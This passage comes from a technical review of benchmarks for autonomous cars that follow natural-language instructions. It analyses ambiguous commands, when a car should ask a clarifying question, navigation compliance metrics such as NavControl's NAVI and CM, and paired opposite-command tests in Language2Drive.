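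This gain is larger than most of the losses in *ICR-Drive*, but the task was easier. The requests concerned speed, stopping, lane changes and letting other cars merge, but never which street to take. The agent also received the exact positions of other vehicles as text, so it did not have to find them in images. A standard phrase also can't restore information the passenger left out.

### The loss that no model can avoid

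Hamid and colleagues count ambiguity among the families that preserve the instruction's goal. "Make a turn up ahead" preserves the goal only if the junction has a single turn. If streets lead off to both sides, a perfect driver who hears only these words will choose the correct one half the time, and would complete a route with two such junctions in a quarter of attempts. Part of the measured loss therefore does not reflect the quality of the model.

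The way the group generated the vague instructions makes the label still more doubtful. For paraphrases and typos, a program classified the intended manoeuvre, picked a template for it and checked that the result still expressed it. The vague templates came from a single list used for all manoeuvres, and the group skipped the check for them because they remove the words it looks for. In one of the illustrated scenes, the original instruction was "Next T-junction, turn right", while the vague version begins with "Continue in" and gives no indication that the car has to turn.

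A tester could find how much of the loss is avoidable by scoring vague instructions separately at junctions with one possible turn and at junctions with several. A capable model should lose almost nothing when only one turn is possible, because it can infer the direction from the road. When there are several, the fair comparison is with a driver who has to guess. *ICR-Drive* does not separate the two cases, so the losses it reports for ambiguous instructions (6 to 34 points) are upper limits on what better language understanding could recover.

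Hamid and colleagues sorted the failed runs into those in which the car left its route and those in which it got stuck or ran out of time. Vague instructions mostly led the car off its route. It picked a plausible exit and drove on, with no outward sign that it lacked information. Typos more often made the car hesitate or stall, which a passenger would at least notice.

### When the car is told to turn right instead

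On the short routes, the misleading templates lowered LMDrive's score by 33.64 points and BEVDriver's by 32.50. Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar wording, which paraphrases also introduce, but the misleading templates lowered scores by more than paraphrases did, by about 19 points for LMDrive and 24 for BEVDriver. A model that ignored its instructions would show no such difference, so the meaning of the words seems to affect where these cars go. The effect is smaller with GPT-4o's rewrites (10 and 4 points). On the full benchmark, LMDrive did slightly better with misleading templates than with vague ones.

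It is less clear what the cars did. LangAuto measures progress along the original route, which turns left. A car that leaves this route loses the rest of its points, whether it obeys "turn right" or becomes confused and takes some other exit. Hamid and colleagues also looked at the infraction score, which rose by 0.006 for LMDrive on the short routes with GPT-4o's misleading instructions. They concluded that the model avoids the conflicting manoeuvre but can no longer complete the route. This does not follow, because a legal right turn is not an infraction.

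A more basic problem with treating these runs as failures is that the misleading text replaces the original instruction, so the model never receives the order to turn left. A passenger who says "Ignore the navigation and turn right" may have changed their mind, in which case the car should turn right. To test whether a model can resist an override, the tester would have to give it the route, the contradicting sentence and a rule about which takes priority. Testing whether it obeys requires recording which exit it takes, as You and colleagues do with their pairs of opposite instructions.

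### Several matches, or none in view

Missing directions are only one way in which a command can be unclear. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, collected others for a test of vision-language models, including commands that fit two objects, commands that fit none and commands that contradict the scene. *Talk2Car* (2019), a collection of commands written for real street images, contains requests that are only implied, such as "My friend is getting out of the car." Speech recognition adds misheard words, as *Vision and Language* (2026) points out, and passengers say things like "right here" without naming a place. The possible remedies differ:

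| What is unclear | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | "Make a turn up ahead" | The road, if there is only one turn; otherwise the passenger |
| Which exit | "Turn left", with two streets on the left | A distance or street name |
| Which object | "Follow the bus", with two buses ahead | A distinguishing detail |
| Whether the object exists | "Follow the white car", with none in view | Waiting, or the passenger |
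| How the parts fit together | "Follow the cyclist" and "continue straight", when the cyclist is riding the other way | The passenger |
| What the passenger wants | "My friend is getting out of the car" | Common sense, or the passenger |

Older systems usually guessed when an instruction was vague. The model in *Towards Understanding End-of-trip Instructions in a Taxi Ride Scenario* (2018) had to find the object a rider described. When several similar objects matched, it picked one at random, even when the rider had said "the second blue truck on the right". The paper suggests solving this through a conversation between rider and driver.

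A conversation isn't always worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the car's best guess is correct, q the probability that it will be correct after asking, L the cost of a mistake and c the cost of the question. Asking pays if

(q − p) × L > c.

If the car is only half sure what the passenger means and a mistake would add a ten-minute detour, it should ask. If it is 95% sure, or the passenger is unlikely to understand the question, it should not. The decision should also account for distance, because at 30 km/h the car travels about 42 metres during a five-second question and answer. If it detects the problem just before the junction, it has to slow down, drive past or guess.

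### Waiting for a turn to appear

A passenger may say "turn left and park near the blue dustbin" when neither the turn nor the dustbin is visible yet. The command is valid, and the car should continue. An earlier method that searched a single image for the target could not do this, because its training images always contained the target. When asked for a left turn that was not in view, it marked some other part of the road.

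Jain, Chhangani and colleagues addressed this problem in *Ground then Navigate* (2023). Their model marks a patch of road that the car should drive to next, and they trained it on CARLA-NAV, a new collection of simulated drives. One person gave a command, another carried it out by clicking on the road ahead, and a third checked the result. The program turned each click into a rectangle of three by four metres, about the size of a car. If the destination was not visible, the second person clicked on a point on the way, for example straight ahead, so the model learned that the correct first response to "turn left" can be to drive straight on.

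The model uses up to eight frames from the drive so far and a drawing of the path already driven. It needs the path because a command can have up to three parts, and the images alone may not show that the car has already completed one, such as a left turn. A conventional planner steers towards the centre of the marked patch. The patch looks larger as the car approaches its final destination, and the car stops once the patch has exceeded a set size five times in a row.

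There were 500 drives for training and only 34 for the final test, in which the model drove the car itself:

| Model | Commands completed |
|---|---|
| Earlier single-image method | 29% |
| Newer image and text features, single image | 47% |
| The same, with the path already driven | 50% |
| The same, with several frames but no path | 55% |
| Several frames and path | 68% |

With the same image and text features, adding memory raised the number of completed drives from 16 to 23 out of 34. The difference is promising, but the sample is small. Jain and colleagues do not report separate results for drives that began with the target out of view. Some of the gain may come from better lane changes or from knowing which parts of a command are finished. In one illustrated failure, the model mistook a bend in the road for a junction and stopped well short of the traffic light it was supposed to reach.

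The car also needs a limit on how long it waits for a turn to appear. Every command in CARLA-NAV leads to a place that exists, because the third person kept only drives that carried out the command correctly. The model therefore has no examples of a turn that never appears. If a passenger asks for a street that the car has already passed, the car should at some point stop looking and tell the passenger that it can't find the street.

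### Asking which object the passenger means

In *Talk2Car* each command refers to one object in an image, and the basic task is to find that object. The dataset has 11,959 commands for 9,217 images from Boston and Singapore. An image contains eleven objects on average, more than four of them of the same class as the target, so a phrase like "the car on the left" is often not enough to identify it. *Predicting Physical World Destinations for Commands Given to Self-Driving Cars* notes that the car must also work out where to drive.

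Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens (2021), in *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car*, added a step in which the system asks the passenger for help:

1. Four or five networks, trained separately on the same task, each choose the object that best fits the command.
2. If they all choose the same object, the system accepts it.
3. If they disagree, the system highlights every object that received a vote on a touch screen.
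4. It can also describe these objects in a question of the form "Do you mean … or …?"

They preferred voting to a single network's own probabilities because such networks tend to be overconfident. Voting also limits the number of options, since four networks can propose at most four objects. The passenger would have to choose between 2.3 objects on average.

According to the paper, this raises the share of correctly identified objects by 9 percentage points. The 12.6-point gain in the abstract applies only to a subset of especially ambiguous scenes. Both figures are theoretical, because no passengers took part and Deruyttere and colleagues assumed that passengers always pick the correct object if it is on the screen.

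The published rates for the version with four networks make it possible to work out what would happen to 100 typical commands:

| Networks | Correct object | Commands out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Chosen | 45.7 |
| Agree | Not chosen | 10.5 |
| Disagree | Among the options | 32.3 |
| Disagree | Not among the options | 11.5 |

Out of 100 commands, the car would identify the correct object in 78 (45.7 + 32.3), but it would have to ask about 44. That is nearly five questions for each additional correct answer, because the best guess would often have been correct anyway. In more than one in ten cases, the networks pick the same wrong object, so the car does not ask. In about as many, the passenger would see a set of options without the correct one, so a "none of these" button would be an obvious addition.

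The benefit also depends on whether people understand the question. Deruyttere and colleagues showed online workers an object and a set of generated descriptions and asked which descriptions matched. With the best generator, the workers were right 70% of the time for the four-network system and 77% for the five-network system. Every option had the same description in 22% of images for the four-network system and 37% for the five-network system, which would produce questions like "Do you mean the first car on the right or the first car on the right?"

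If passengers relied on the words alone and chose correctly as often as these workers did, a car with four networks would recover 0.70 × 32.3, or about 23, of the uncertain commands. That would bring its total to 68 correct in 100, no better than the roughly 69 it gets by guessing. The calculation is crude because the workers judged descriptions and did not choose a destination, but it shows how much of the benefit depends on the touch screen. In a survey of 254 people by the same group, 55% said they would feel more confident with both a screen and a spoken question, and 39% preferred the screen alone.

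### Recent systems that ask

A system must detect that a command is unclear before it can ask a useful question. Zhang and colleagues tested this with pictures from real drives and counted an answer as safe if the model asked for clarification. Most open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters did poorly on the full benchmark, which also covers malicious commands and false descriptions of the scene, and the smallest did worst. The section on unclear commands contains no clear ones, so a model that always asked for clarification would get full marks there.

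*From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by mixing clear and unclear requests to an in-car voice assistant. Its 202 scenarios concern functions such as door locks and air conditioning, and the model has to choose one of seven responses, including carrying out the request, refusing it and asking for clarification. The correct response is to ask for clarification in 20 scenarios and to act at once in 41.

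| Model | Asked when it should | Acted when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 of 20 | 12 of 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 20 | 32 of 41 |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 35 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 18 of 20 | 39 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 19 of 20 | 40 of 41 |

The two Gemini models rarely missed an unclear request, and they did not constantly ask for clarification. However, Afroze and colleagues gave every model written rules for choosing a response and a complete text description of the situation. A driving model would have to work out from its cameras that there are two buses ahead. It may also have to run on a computer in the car, which favors small models, and the small models did worst in both tests.

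The agent that Qu and colleagues built can hold a command for clarification, but it does so when the command may be dangerous, not when it is vague. Jev estimates the probability that a request is unsafe. The agent refuses the request at 0.8 or above, holds it between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise continues. For example, it held a request to stay glued to the bumper of the car ahead. "Make a turn up ahead" would probably pass because nothing about it is dangerous. Nobody answers in the simulation, so holding a command has the same effect as refusing it, and the experiments don't measure what a conversation would add.

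Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, describe a system that gives the passenger explanations rather than asking questions. One language model assigns each spoken request to one of three commands (fast, comfort or stop) and passes that command to the driving policy. When the car's action conflicts with the request, for example at a red light, another language model explains why. The test road has one lane in each direction and the car cannot turn, so the street the passenger means is always clear.

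*SAIN* (2026) compares versions of a mobile robot that searches for a described object, with and without dialogue. The robot failed 442 times without dialogue and 373 times with the full system, a 16% reduction if both versions made the same number of attempts. Cases in which it reached the right area but did not finish correctly fell from 212 to 93. Cases in which it stopped without ever having reached the target rose from 106 to 191, which *SAIN* attributes to remaining ambiguity. Adding questions to tell similar objects apart did not reduce total failures, which were 413 with those questions and 397 when the robot asked only for information about the target.

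When nobody is available to answer, a car can give less weight to a command that does not seem to fit the scene. *Cartender* (2026) describes a driving model that scores this fit and reduces the command's influence when the score is low. With this mechanism, the model carried out 14.2% of impossible commands instead of 53.4%, but it also followed fewer of the possible ones, 43.8% instead of 61.6%. The average rate of correct behavior across the two kinds of command rose from 54.1% to 64.8%. Weakening every command by the same amount raises it to 61.9%, so most of the gain comes from giving all commands less weight rather than from detecting the bad ones.

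The same score might be more useful for deciding when the car should ask the passenger about a command. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags 74% of the impossible commands, and 77% of the commands it flags are impossible. If the car asked about each flagged command, about a quarter of its questions would be unnecessary. That would annoy passengers, but they would still get the turn they wanted, whereas a model that discounts the command without asking may drive past it.

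## Different turn commands at the same recorded intersection

Asking the passenger does not help if the command is clear and the model fails to follow it. Recorded driving data make this failure hard to detect, because each scene comes with only one command, which matches what the driver did. A model trained and tested on such recordings is therefore never given commands to take different exits from the same junction. NavControl, a dataset that researchers from BMW and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology first posted in December 2025, adds the missing commands to 14,918 recorded scenes.

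### Commands computed from the recorded path

nuScenes contains no navigation data, as *Utilizing Navigation Paths to Generate Target Points for Enhanced End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out, so its commands also come from the recorded path. *BEVCast* (2026) traces them to an earlier planner, ST-P3. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, give the usual rule. The command is "turn left" or "turn right" if the car moves more than two metres to that side within the next three seconds, and "go straight" otherwise. The planner UniAD learned from labels of this kind, which according to Gao and colleagues depend only on the last point of the recorded path.

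Like NAVSIM's rule, this one labels some bends as turns. At 30 km/h a car covers 25 m in three seconds, so the rule labels any bend with a radius below about 150 m as a turn. A driver waiting at a red light to turn left gets "go straight", because the car will not move in the next three seconds.

The label also reveals part of the path that the model has to predict. Zhai and colleagues built a deliberately simple model whose only inputs are the car's recent positions, speed, acceleration and command. Its average error was 0.35 m without the command and 0.29 m with it, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a planner that uses cameras. The command lowers the error because it is derived from that path. The model has no input that shows junctions, so the improvement is not evidence that it would take the correct exit.

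Turns are also rare in nuScenes. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* classifies 73.9% of the dataset as driving straight ahead. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) kept only 17 of the 150 validation scenes when it selected for turns.

For some planners, it would be easy to see the path planned under another command. VAD, as Hua and colleagues describe, computes a path for each of three commands and outputs the one for the command it was given. However, the recording provides a correct path for only one of the three. *OpenDriveVLA* (2025) shows its model's plans for "turn right" and "keep forward" at a junction where the driver turned right. Each plan follows its command, but a single junction does not give a success rate.

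NAVSIM has the same limitation. Gao and colleagues examined 2,406 of its test moments in which the driver turns by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. In about half, the car is already turning when the test begins. Even when the turn is about to start, the road layout and the car's recent motion lead models to plan a turn in 92% to 97% of cases. The group changed WA-JEPA's command to "straight" in 300 recorded turns, and the planner still followed the driver's turn in 279.

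### The PDM score

NAVSIM's main mark, the PDM score, does little to expose such behavior. In the short simulation behind it, other vehicles repeat their recorded motion. The score is

PDM = NC × DAC × (5 × TTC + 5 × EP + 2 × C) / 12.

*FPD-Drive* (2026) defines the five parts, each of which lies between 0 and 1:

- NC: the car causes no collision.
- DAC: the whole car stays on the drivable area.
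- TTC: the time to a possible collision stays above a fixed threshold.
- EP: progress along the route's centreline, compared with that of a reference planner.
- C: comfort.

Only EP depends on which exit the route takes. Suppose the route turns left, but a planner drives safely straight on and makes half the expected progress along the route. With full marks for everything else, it scores (5 + 2.5 + 2)/12, or 79 out of 100. Even with no progress, it would score 58.

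The real loss can be much smaller. At the start of one right turn, Gao and colleagues compared two versions of garage, an open planner that normally receives route points. The version with route points planned the turn and scored 0.98. The version without them planned to go almost straight on and scored 0.95. (These scores come from NAVSIM's second version, which also checks traffic lights and driving against the traffic.)

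### How NavControl adds the missing commands

Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, built NavControl from NAVSIM's recordings and maps. Their program works in five steps:

1. It follows the map forward from the car for up to ten road segments and lists the lanes that lead out of each one. It compares the heading at the end of each of these lanes with the heading of the current lane. A difference of more than 30 degrees to the left counts as "left", more than 30 degrees to the right as "right", and anything else as "straight".
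2. It treats a segment as a junction if at least two of the three directions are available.
3. It estimates when the car will arrive by dividing the distance by the car's speed, or by 5 m/s if the car is slower. It discards junctions more than two seconds away, since a four-second plan might not show which exit the car takes.
4. For each direction, it extends a route to at least 80 m from the car and computes a smooth centreline.
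5. It runs NAVSIM's simulator on 4,096 candidate paths, separately for each command, and stores the scores.

The result is 34,268 direction samples, each pairing a scene with one possible command. Every scene offers two or three directions, so 10,486 scenes must have two and 4,432 must have three. Wu and colleagues set aside 1,512 scenes with 3,531 samples for testing.

No one drove the added routes, so a command to take one may come too late for the car to follow, even though the route exists on the map. A car travelling at 50 km/h is 14 m from a junction one second before reaching it. To enter the turn at 20 km/h, it would have to brake at nearly 6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. The map search also lists the exits of the whole road, so the requested turn may start from another lane. Some failures on NavControl are therefore reasonable decisions to carry on. Unlike Li and colleagues,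 NavControl does not score such late commands separately.

### Measuring compliance

Wu and colleagues call their measure of obedience Navigation Compliance, or NAVI. It is 1 if the last point of the planned path lies on a lane of the commanded route and 0 if it does not. Any lane of that route will do. The controllability measure, CM, combines NAVI with the PDM score over the set C of possible commands in a scene:

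CM = (1/|C|) × Σ NAVI(T_c) × PDM(T_c), summed over all c in C,

where T_c is the path that the planner produces for command c. A safe path to the wrong exit counts as zero.

A planner that always goes straight at a junction with three exits, with a PDM score of 0.9 each time, would have a CM of (0 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.30, because its NAVI is 1 for "straight" and 0 for "left" and "right". With a perfect PDM score, its CM would be 0.33, or 0.50 at a junction with only two directions. CM therefore gives partial credit to a planner that ignores the command, while tests that require success on two opposite commands in the same scene give it none.

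The baseline is similar across the whole test set. A planner that always takes the recorded driver's exit complies with one command per scene, or 1,512 of 3,531 commands, which gives a NAVI of about 43 out of 100.

NAVI can score a planner too low or too high. A planner that turns left as requested but runs wide and ends up off the lane gets 0, the same score as one that ignored the command. A path that stops short of the junction could get 1 for every command, because the approach road is part of every route.

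### NaviHydra and the effect of the new data

The group's own planner, NaviHydra, extends Hydra-MDP, which chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths. For each candidate, Hydra-MDP predicts the scores that NAVSIM's simulator would give it and how closely it resembles the human path. It then selects the candidate with the best weighted total. A path's scores for collisions, drivable area and comfort don't depend on the command, so most of these predictions give no reason to choose a different exit when the command changes.

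NaviHydra also predicts each candidate's NAVI. Its trajectory gathering step reads features from an internal map of the surroundings at each candidate's eight points. The command affects both this map and the description of each candidate.

A candidate that departs from the command can still win, because the total score adds the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, with weights of 0.99 for time to collision, 0.90 for drivable area and 0.25 for NAVI. Suppose one candidate has a 95% chance of being on the commanded route and another has 5%. The first gains an advantage of 0.25 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 0.74. If everything else is equal and the second has a 95% chance of keeping a safe time to collision, it still wins when the first candidate's chance of doing so falls below about 45%. That is sensible when the danger is real, but an exaggerated estimate of danger can also override a feasible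 command.

Wu and colleagues trained four planners with and without the NavControl scenes. Each cell gives the result without them and then with them:

| Planner | NAVI | PDM score | CM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 / 70.2 | 68.8 / 61.8 | 49.9 / 48.6 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 / 81.5 | 83.4 / 72.6 | 59.4 / 62.6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 / 74.8 | 91.4 / 88.3 | 63.8 / 66.5 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 / 87.6 | 91.4 / 88.0 | 67.6 / 77.5 |

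The paper's main claim is that Hydra-MDP ignored more than 30% of alternative commands, based on its NAVI score of 69.6. That score is an average that also includes the commands the recorded drivers carried out, which planners follow nearly every time. If Hydra-MDP followed all of those, it complied with only about 47% of the alternatives. By the same calculation, NaviHydra complied with about 54% before the new training data and 78% afterwards. Hydra-MDP's 47% is close to the 45% that Li and colleagues found for exits within reach.

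The table also shows that the PDM score depends little on whether a plan follows the command. CM counts only the points that Hydra-MDP earned with compliant plans, so the remaining 91.4 − 63.8 = 27.6 points come from the 30.4% of plans that did not comply. Assuming the paper averages all three measures in the same way, those plans averaged about 91 and the compliant ones about 92, even though the simulator measured progress along the commanded route.

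Training on the added scenes raised NAVI for all four planners, but it also lowered every planner's PDM score and slightly lowered SSR's CM. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the difficulty of turns. Both versions of each planner were tested on the same scenes, so this explanation works only if the retrained planners attempt turns that the original ones skipped.

The substitute training paths may be another cause. TransFuser and SSR learn by copying a path, and no human path exists for an added command, so the group gave them the candidate with the highest CM. Such a path may not follow smoothly from the car's current motion. TransFuser's comfort score fell from 99.8 to 89.9 and SSR's from 95.4 to 80.9, while NaviHydra's fell only from 99.2 to 96.4.

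Besides additional scenes, the planner needs a training target that depends on the command. Without the NAVI prediction, NaviHydra's CM fell from 77.5 to 55.8. On the ordinary NAVSIM test, where each scene has only the recorded command, NAVI fell only from 98.0 to 97.8 and the PDM score from 92.7 to 92.1, so a developer using that test alone would have seen almost no reason to include the prediction.

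The paper's two main results, a PDM score of 92.7 and a CM of 77.5, come from different versions of NaviHydra. The version that scored 92.7 uses a laser scanner as well as cameras. With cameras alone, NaviHydra scored 89.3 on the ordinary test, and Hydra-MDP scored 89.0 with the same candidates and sensors. Nearly all of NaviHydra's advantage in this comparison is therefore in following commands.

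### Two exits on the same side

Even a perfectly obedient planner can take the wrong road if the command does not identify the exit. Imagine a junction with four exits, at 20, 40 and 100 degrees to the left and 80 degrees to the right. The car is 10 m away, and each exit has a route point 20 m along it:

| Exit | Command under the 30-degree rule | Position of the route point | Direction of the point from the car |
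|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | Straight | 28.8 m ahead, 6.8 m left | 13° left |
| 40° left | Left | 25.3 m ahead, 12.9 m left | 27° left |
| 100° left | Left | 6.5 m ahead, 19.7 m left | 72° left |
| 80° right | Right | 13.5 m ahead, 19.7 m right | 56° right |

The exits at 40 and 100 degrees have the same command, so a planner that receives only "left" cannot determine which one is meant, however much data it has trained on. NavControl's scoring builds one route per direction, so a planner that takes the other left exit gets a NAVI of 0 even though it turned left. The rule can also conflict with ordinary speech. If the main road bends 35 degrees to the left and a lane leads straight on, staying on the main road counts as "left".

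A route point distinguishes all four exits, and its direction alone may be enough to do so. *Utilizing Navigation Paths to Generate Target Points for Enhanced End-to-End Autonomous Driving* uses only the direction because its Google Maps routes can be several metres away from the path the car actually drove. However, the directions to different exits are closer together when the car is farther away. From 100 m before the junction, the points for the two left exits are only about five degrees apart.

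### Route points and their shortcuts

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained two versions of TransFuser in CARLA. One received a coded command, such as "turn right at the next intersection", and the other received the next route point. The points lay in the middle of the lane, about 30 m apart on average. On 16 routes in towns not used for training, the version given commands completed 56% of the route on average, and the version given points completed 84%. The version given commands took a wrong turn or strayed far from its lane 0.86 times per kilometre, while the version given points never did.

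Better information about the exit is only part of the explanation. A route point also marks the middle of the lane, and the recorded driver always passes through it, so the model can learn to steer straight at the point. When Jaeger and colleagues forced the car out of its lane, the planned path led to the nearest point, which brought the car back and corrected the accumulated steering errors. This helps as long as the point is close, but if the point lies beyond a bend, steering straight at it makes the car cut the corner and enter the oncoming lane.

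In one such case, TransFuser had recognised the road layout quite accurately, but its path still pointed towards the route point. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the cause was averaging the image features over the whole scene, which loses their positions. They replaced the averaging with an attention mechanism that keeps the positions. Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. When they also trained with shifted and rotated camera views, these collisions fell to 0.10 per kilometre.

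In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) found that a successor of this improved model still steered aggressively towards a point in the next lane regardless of traffic, and did so even when the point was inside an obstacle. In a roundabout, where the next point can be behind the car, its plan sometimes failed completely. They identified two causes. A single point does not show how the car should get there, for example whether it should change lanes first. The model also received the point only in a small final stage, after it had processed the scene. This stage adjusted the steering but not the speed, so a car that had left its route could turn sharply towards the point without slowing down.

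Nguyen and colleagues removed that stage and gave the model the point together with the scene features. They then replaced the single point with three: the previous, the current and the next one. The table gives CARLA driving scores (route completion multiplied by an infraction factor) on two benchmarks, with the spread over three training runs:

| Model | Longest6 v2, routes of about 2 km | Bench2Drive, routes of about 150 m |
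|---|---|---|
| One point, added in the final stage | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |
| One point, given with the scene | 40.70 ± 2.86 | 87.26 ± 0.47 |
| Three points, given with the scene | 42.13 ± 0.75 | 89.29 ± 0.45 |

Changing where the point enters the model clearly helped on both benchmarks. The benefit of three points is convincing only on the short routes, since the gain on the long ones is smaller than the spread between training runs. The changes also made the car leave its route more often, because it no longer steered straight back to a point after drifting away.

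Gao and colleagues tested turns of about 90 degrees in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real recordings. When the planner garage was given points from the recorded path, it went straight or turned the wrong way in 3% of runs. An earlier training stage of the same planner, which takes no navigation input, made these errors in 39% of runs. UniAD almost never made them, although it receives only a three-way command, so such a command can be enough where each side has one exit. Planners could still choose the correct exit and fail to complete the turn. UniAD left the road or hit something beside it in 36% of runs, and garage did so in 22%.

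## Opposite instructions in the same scene

A single run rarely shows whether a car ignored its command or failed while following it. Language2Drive, the benchmark that You and colleagues published in October 2026, therefore runs every scene twice, with opposite commands. No model in its CARLA test carried out both commands in more than about 1% of pairs of runs. But the models seldom completed even one command, which makes this result harder to interpret.

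### How Language2Drive forms a pair

The two runs in each pair have the same road, starting position and other traffic, but the model gets a different command in each. Both commands are feasible, but following one rules out following the other. The CARLA part has 64 such scenes and three wordings of every command, which gives 384 runs and 192 pairs per model. To check that the tasks were possible, You and colleagues first tested them with a driving program that had access to the hidden task data. It completed both commands in every scene under three random seeds.

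The model receives the command, its sensor data, the car's own motion and some neutral context. It is not given the target, the reference path or the scoring rules, because a route point or a turn code would reveal the manoeuvre without the sentence. In *NudgeVAD*, Yang, Chen and Chen (2026) measured how much a turn code can mask the sentence's effect. They added a language module to the planner VAD and tested it on nuScenes scenes with written instructions. With a reliable turn code, the sentence lowered the average error over six seconds by 0.003 m. When they trained and tested the model with random codes, removing the sentence raised the error from 2.81 m to 3.17 m.

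Language2Drive sorts its commands into four scopes, with 16 CARLA scenes in each:

| Scope | Command | Opposite command |
|---|---|---|
| Single action | "Turn left at this intersection." | "Go straight through this intersection." |
| Lasting behavior | "Safely pass the slow truck." | "Do not overtake; remain behind the slow truck." |
| Named target | "Park in space B204." | "Park in space B205." |
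| Program of several steps | "First visit B208, then go to F206." | "First visit F206, then go to B208." |

Only seven of the 64 scenes involve choosing an exit at a junction, and in another four the instruction names the street to take. Twenty-four take place in a car park. The overall scores are therefore a weaker measure of turns than the benchmark's name might suggest.

A program judges every run from the car's recorded positions and speeds. The strict verdict for command j, whose opposite is k, is

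s_j = O_j × (1 − O_k) × S × P × T × H.

Every factor is 0 or 1. O_j is 1 if the run meets the criterion for its own command, and O_k is 1 if it meets the opposite command's criterion. The other factors stand for safety, progress, timing and stability. In CARLA, a collision, leaving the road or running a red light sets the safety factor, S, to 0. The default criterion for parking requires the car to fit its bay to within 0.2 m, point within 15 degrees of the right direction and stand still for three seconds.

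### Single and paired success

For one pair, let x be 1 if the car completes the first command and 0 if it does not, and let y be the same for the second. Language2Drive calls its rate of single success SISR and its rate of paired success CFPS:

SISR = 100 × average of (x + y)/2

CFPS = 100 × average of x × y

Since x and y can only be 0 or 1, (x + y)/2 = xy + |x − y|/2. The last term is 1/2 for pairs in which exactly one run succeeds and 0 otherwise, so SISR exceeds CFPS by half the percentage of such pairs.

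Suppose a test pairs "turn left" with "go straight" in every scene, and a car drives perfectly but always turns left. It completes the first command and fails the second every time, so x = 1 and y = 0. Its SISR is 50 and its CFPS is 0. You et al. prove that no policy that ignores its command can do better on either score, provided that both runs start identically and share all their randomness.

A policy that ignores the words can still complete a pair by chance if its choices are random. Suppose it goes left with probability p and straight otherwise, independently in each run. The probability that it goes left in the first run and straight in the second, as instructed, is p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is 0.5. Giving both runs the same random seed does not always prevent this, because programs that run in parallel can draw their random numbers in a different order. A few completed pairs are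 therefore weak evidence that a model uses language.

### Results in CARLA

You et al. compared six models. SimLingo and LMDrive learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, and SimLingo's training included alternative commands for the same scene. The other four learned from recordings of real roads. The last column scores ordinary driving on 24 separate routes. The score is the share of the route completed, from 0 to 1, with a deduction if the car takes longer than a reference driver.

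| Model | Runs completed, of 384 (SISR) | Pairs completed, of 192 (CFPS) | Progress on ordinary routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 47 (12.24%) | 0 | 0.27 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 31 (8.07%) | 2 (1.04%) | 0.30 |
| SimLingo | 30 (7.81%) | 2 (1.04%) | 0.77 |
| Qwen-Drive | 7 (1.82%) | 0 | 0.01 |
| OneVL | 2 (0.52%) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Impromptu-VLA | 1 (0.26%) | 0 | 0.02 |

You et al. describe models that drive well but are poorly controlled by language. In CARLA, the results in the last column hardly support the claim that they drive well. Qwen-Drive, OneVL and Impromptu-VLA made almost no progress on ordinary routes, or progressed extremely slowly. The simulated images look unlike their training data, and an adapter requests a new plan only once per simulated second. Their failure to carry out commands under these conditions is therefore little evidence of how they treat language.

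Both pairs that SimLingo completed were choices of exit at a junction. There were 21 such pairs, from seven junctions with three wordings each, so it completed about one in ten. In one of Alpamayo's pairs, the car passed a slow vehicle or followed it, as requested. The other pair was about which lane to keep to.

Averaged over the six models, single success was 5.2% for single actions, 9.6% for lasting behavior, 4.5% for named targets and 1.2% for programs. Lasting behavior may have scored highest because a cautious car might do some of these things, such as staying behind a truck, without being told. All seven successful programs required the car to keep doing something until an event occurred. None of the 504 runs with ordered visits, conditions or a return to a remembered place succeeded.

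Alpamayo failed in very different ways. When told not to overtake the truck, it made the wrong choice and overtook it, and its written reasoning described the pass. In the car park, it drove more than 160 m under each of the commands for B204 and B205 but never parked in either space. In a run that required it to visit one bay and return to another, it hit a fixed object and stood still for about 95% of the time, which even a perfect understanding of English would not have prevented.

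### What the 93.2% measures

The six models completed 118 of 2,304 runs, or 5.1%. Eight of these successes belong to the four completed pairs. The other 110 make up 93.2% of the successes, which is the headline figure.

Suppose a car understands every command but completes each manoeuvre only with probability s, independently each time. It would complete both commands of a pair with probability s², and a fraction 1 − s of its successes would be one-sided, meaning that it failed the opposite command. At s = 8%, it would complete 0.64% of pairs, and 92% of its successes would be one-sided. A car that ignores its commands, always attempts the same one of the two manoeuvres and completes it 16% of the time would also have a SISR of 8, but it would complete no pairs, and all its successes would be one-sided. Over 192 pairs, the two cars would differ by about one completed pair.

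Alpamayo and SimLingo each completed both instructions in two pairs, slightly more than expected from a car that understands every command but drives clumsily. If all six models had understood every command and succeeded independently at their own measured rates, about 91% of their successes would still have been one-sided, meaning that the model completed one instruction in a pair but not its opposite. The observed share was 93.2%, which is hardly different.

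LMDrive is an apparent exception, but the evidence is weak. It completed no pairs, whereas about three would be expected at its success rate if successes were independent. However, its 47 successes come from only 17 of the 128 commands, 14 of which it completed in all three wordings. If 17 commands were scattered at random over the 64 scenes, there would be about a 30% chance that no scene contained two of them.

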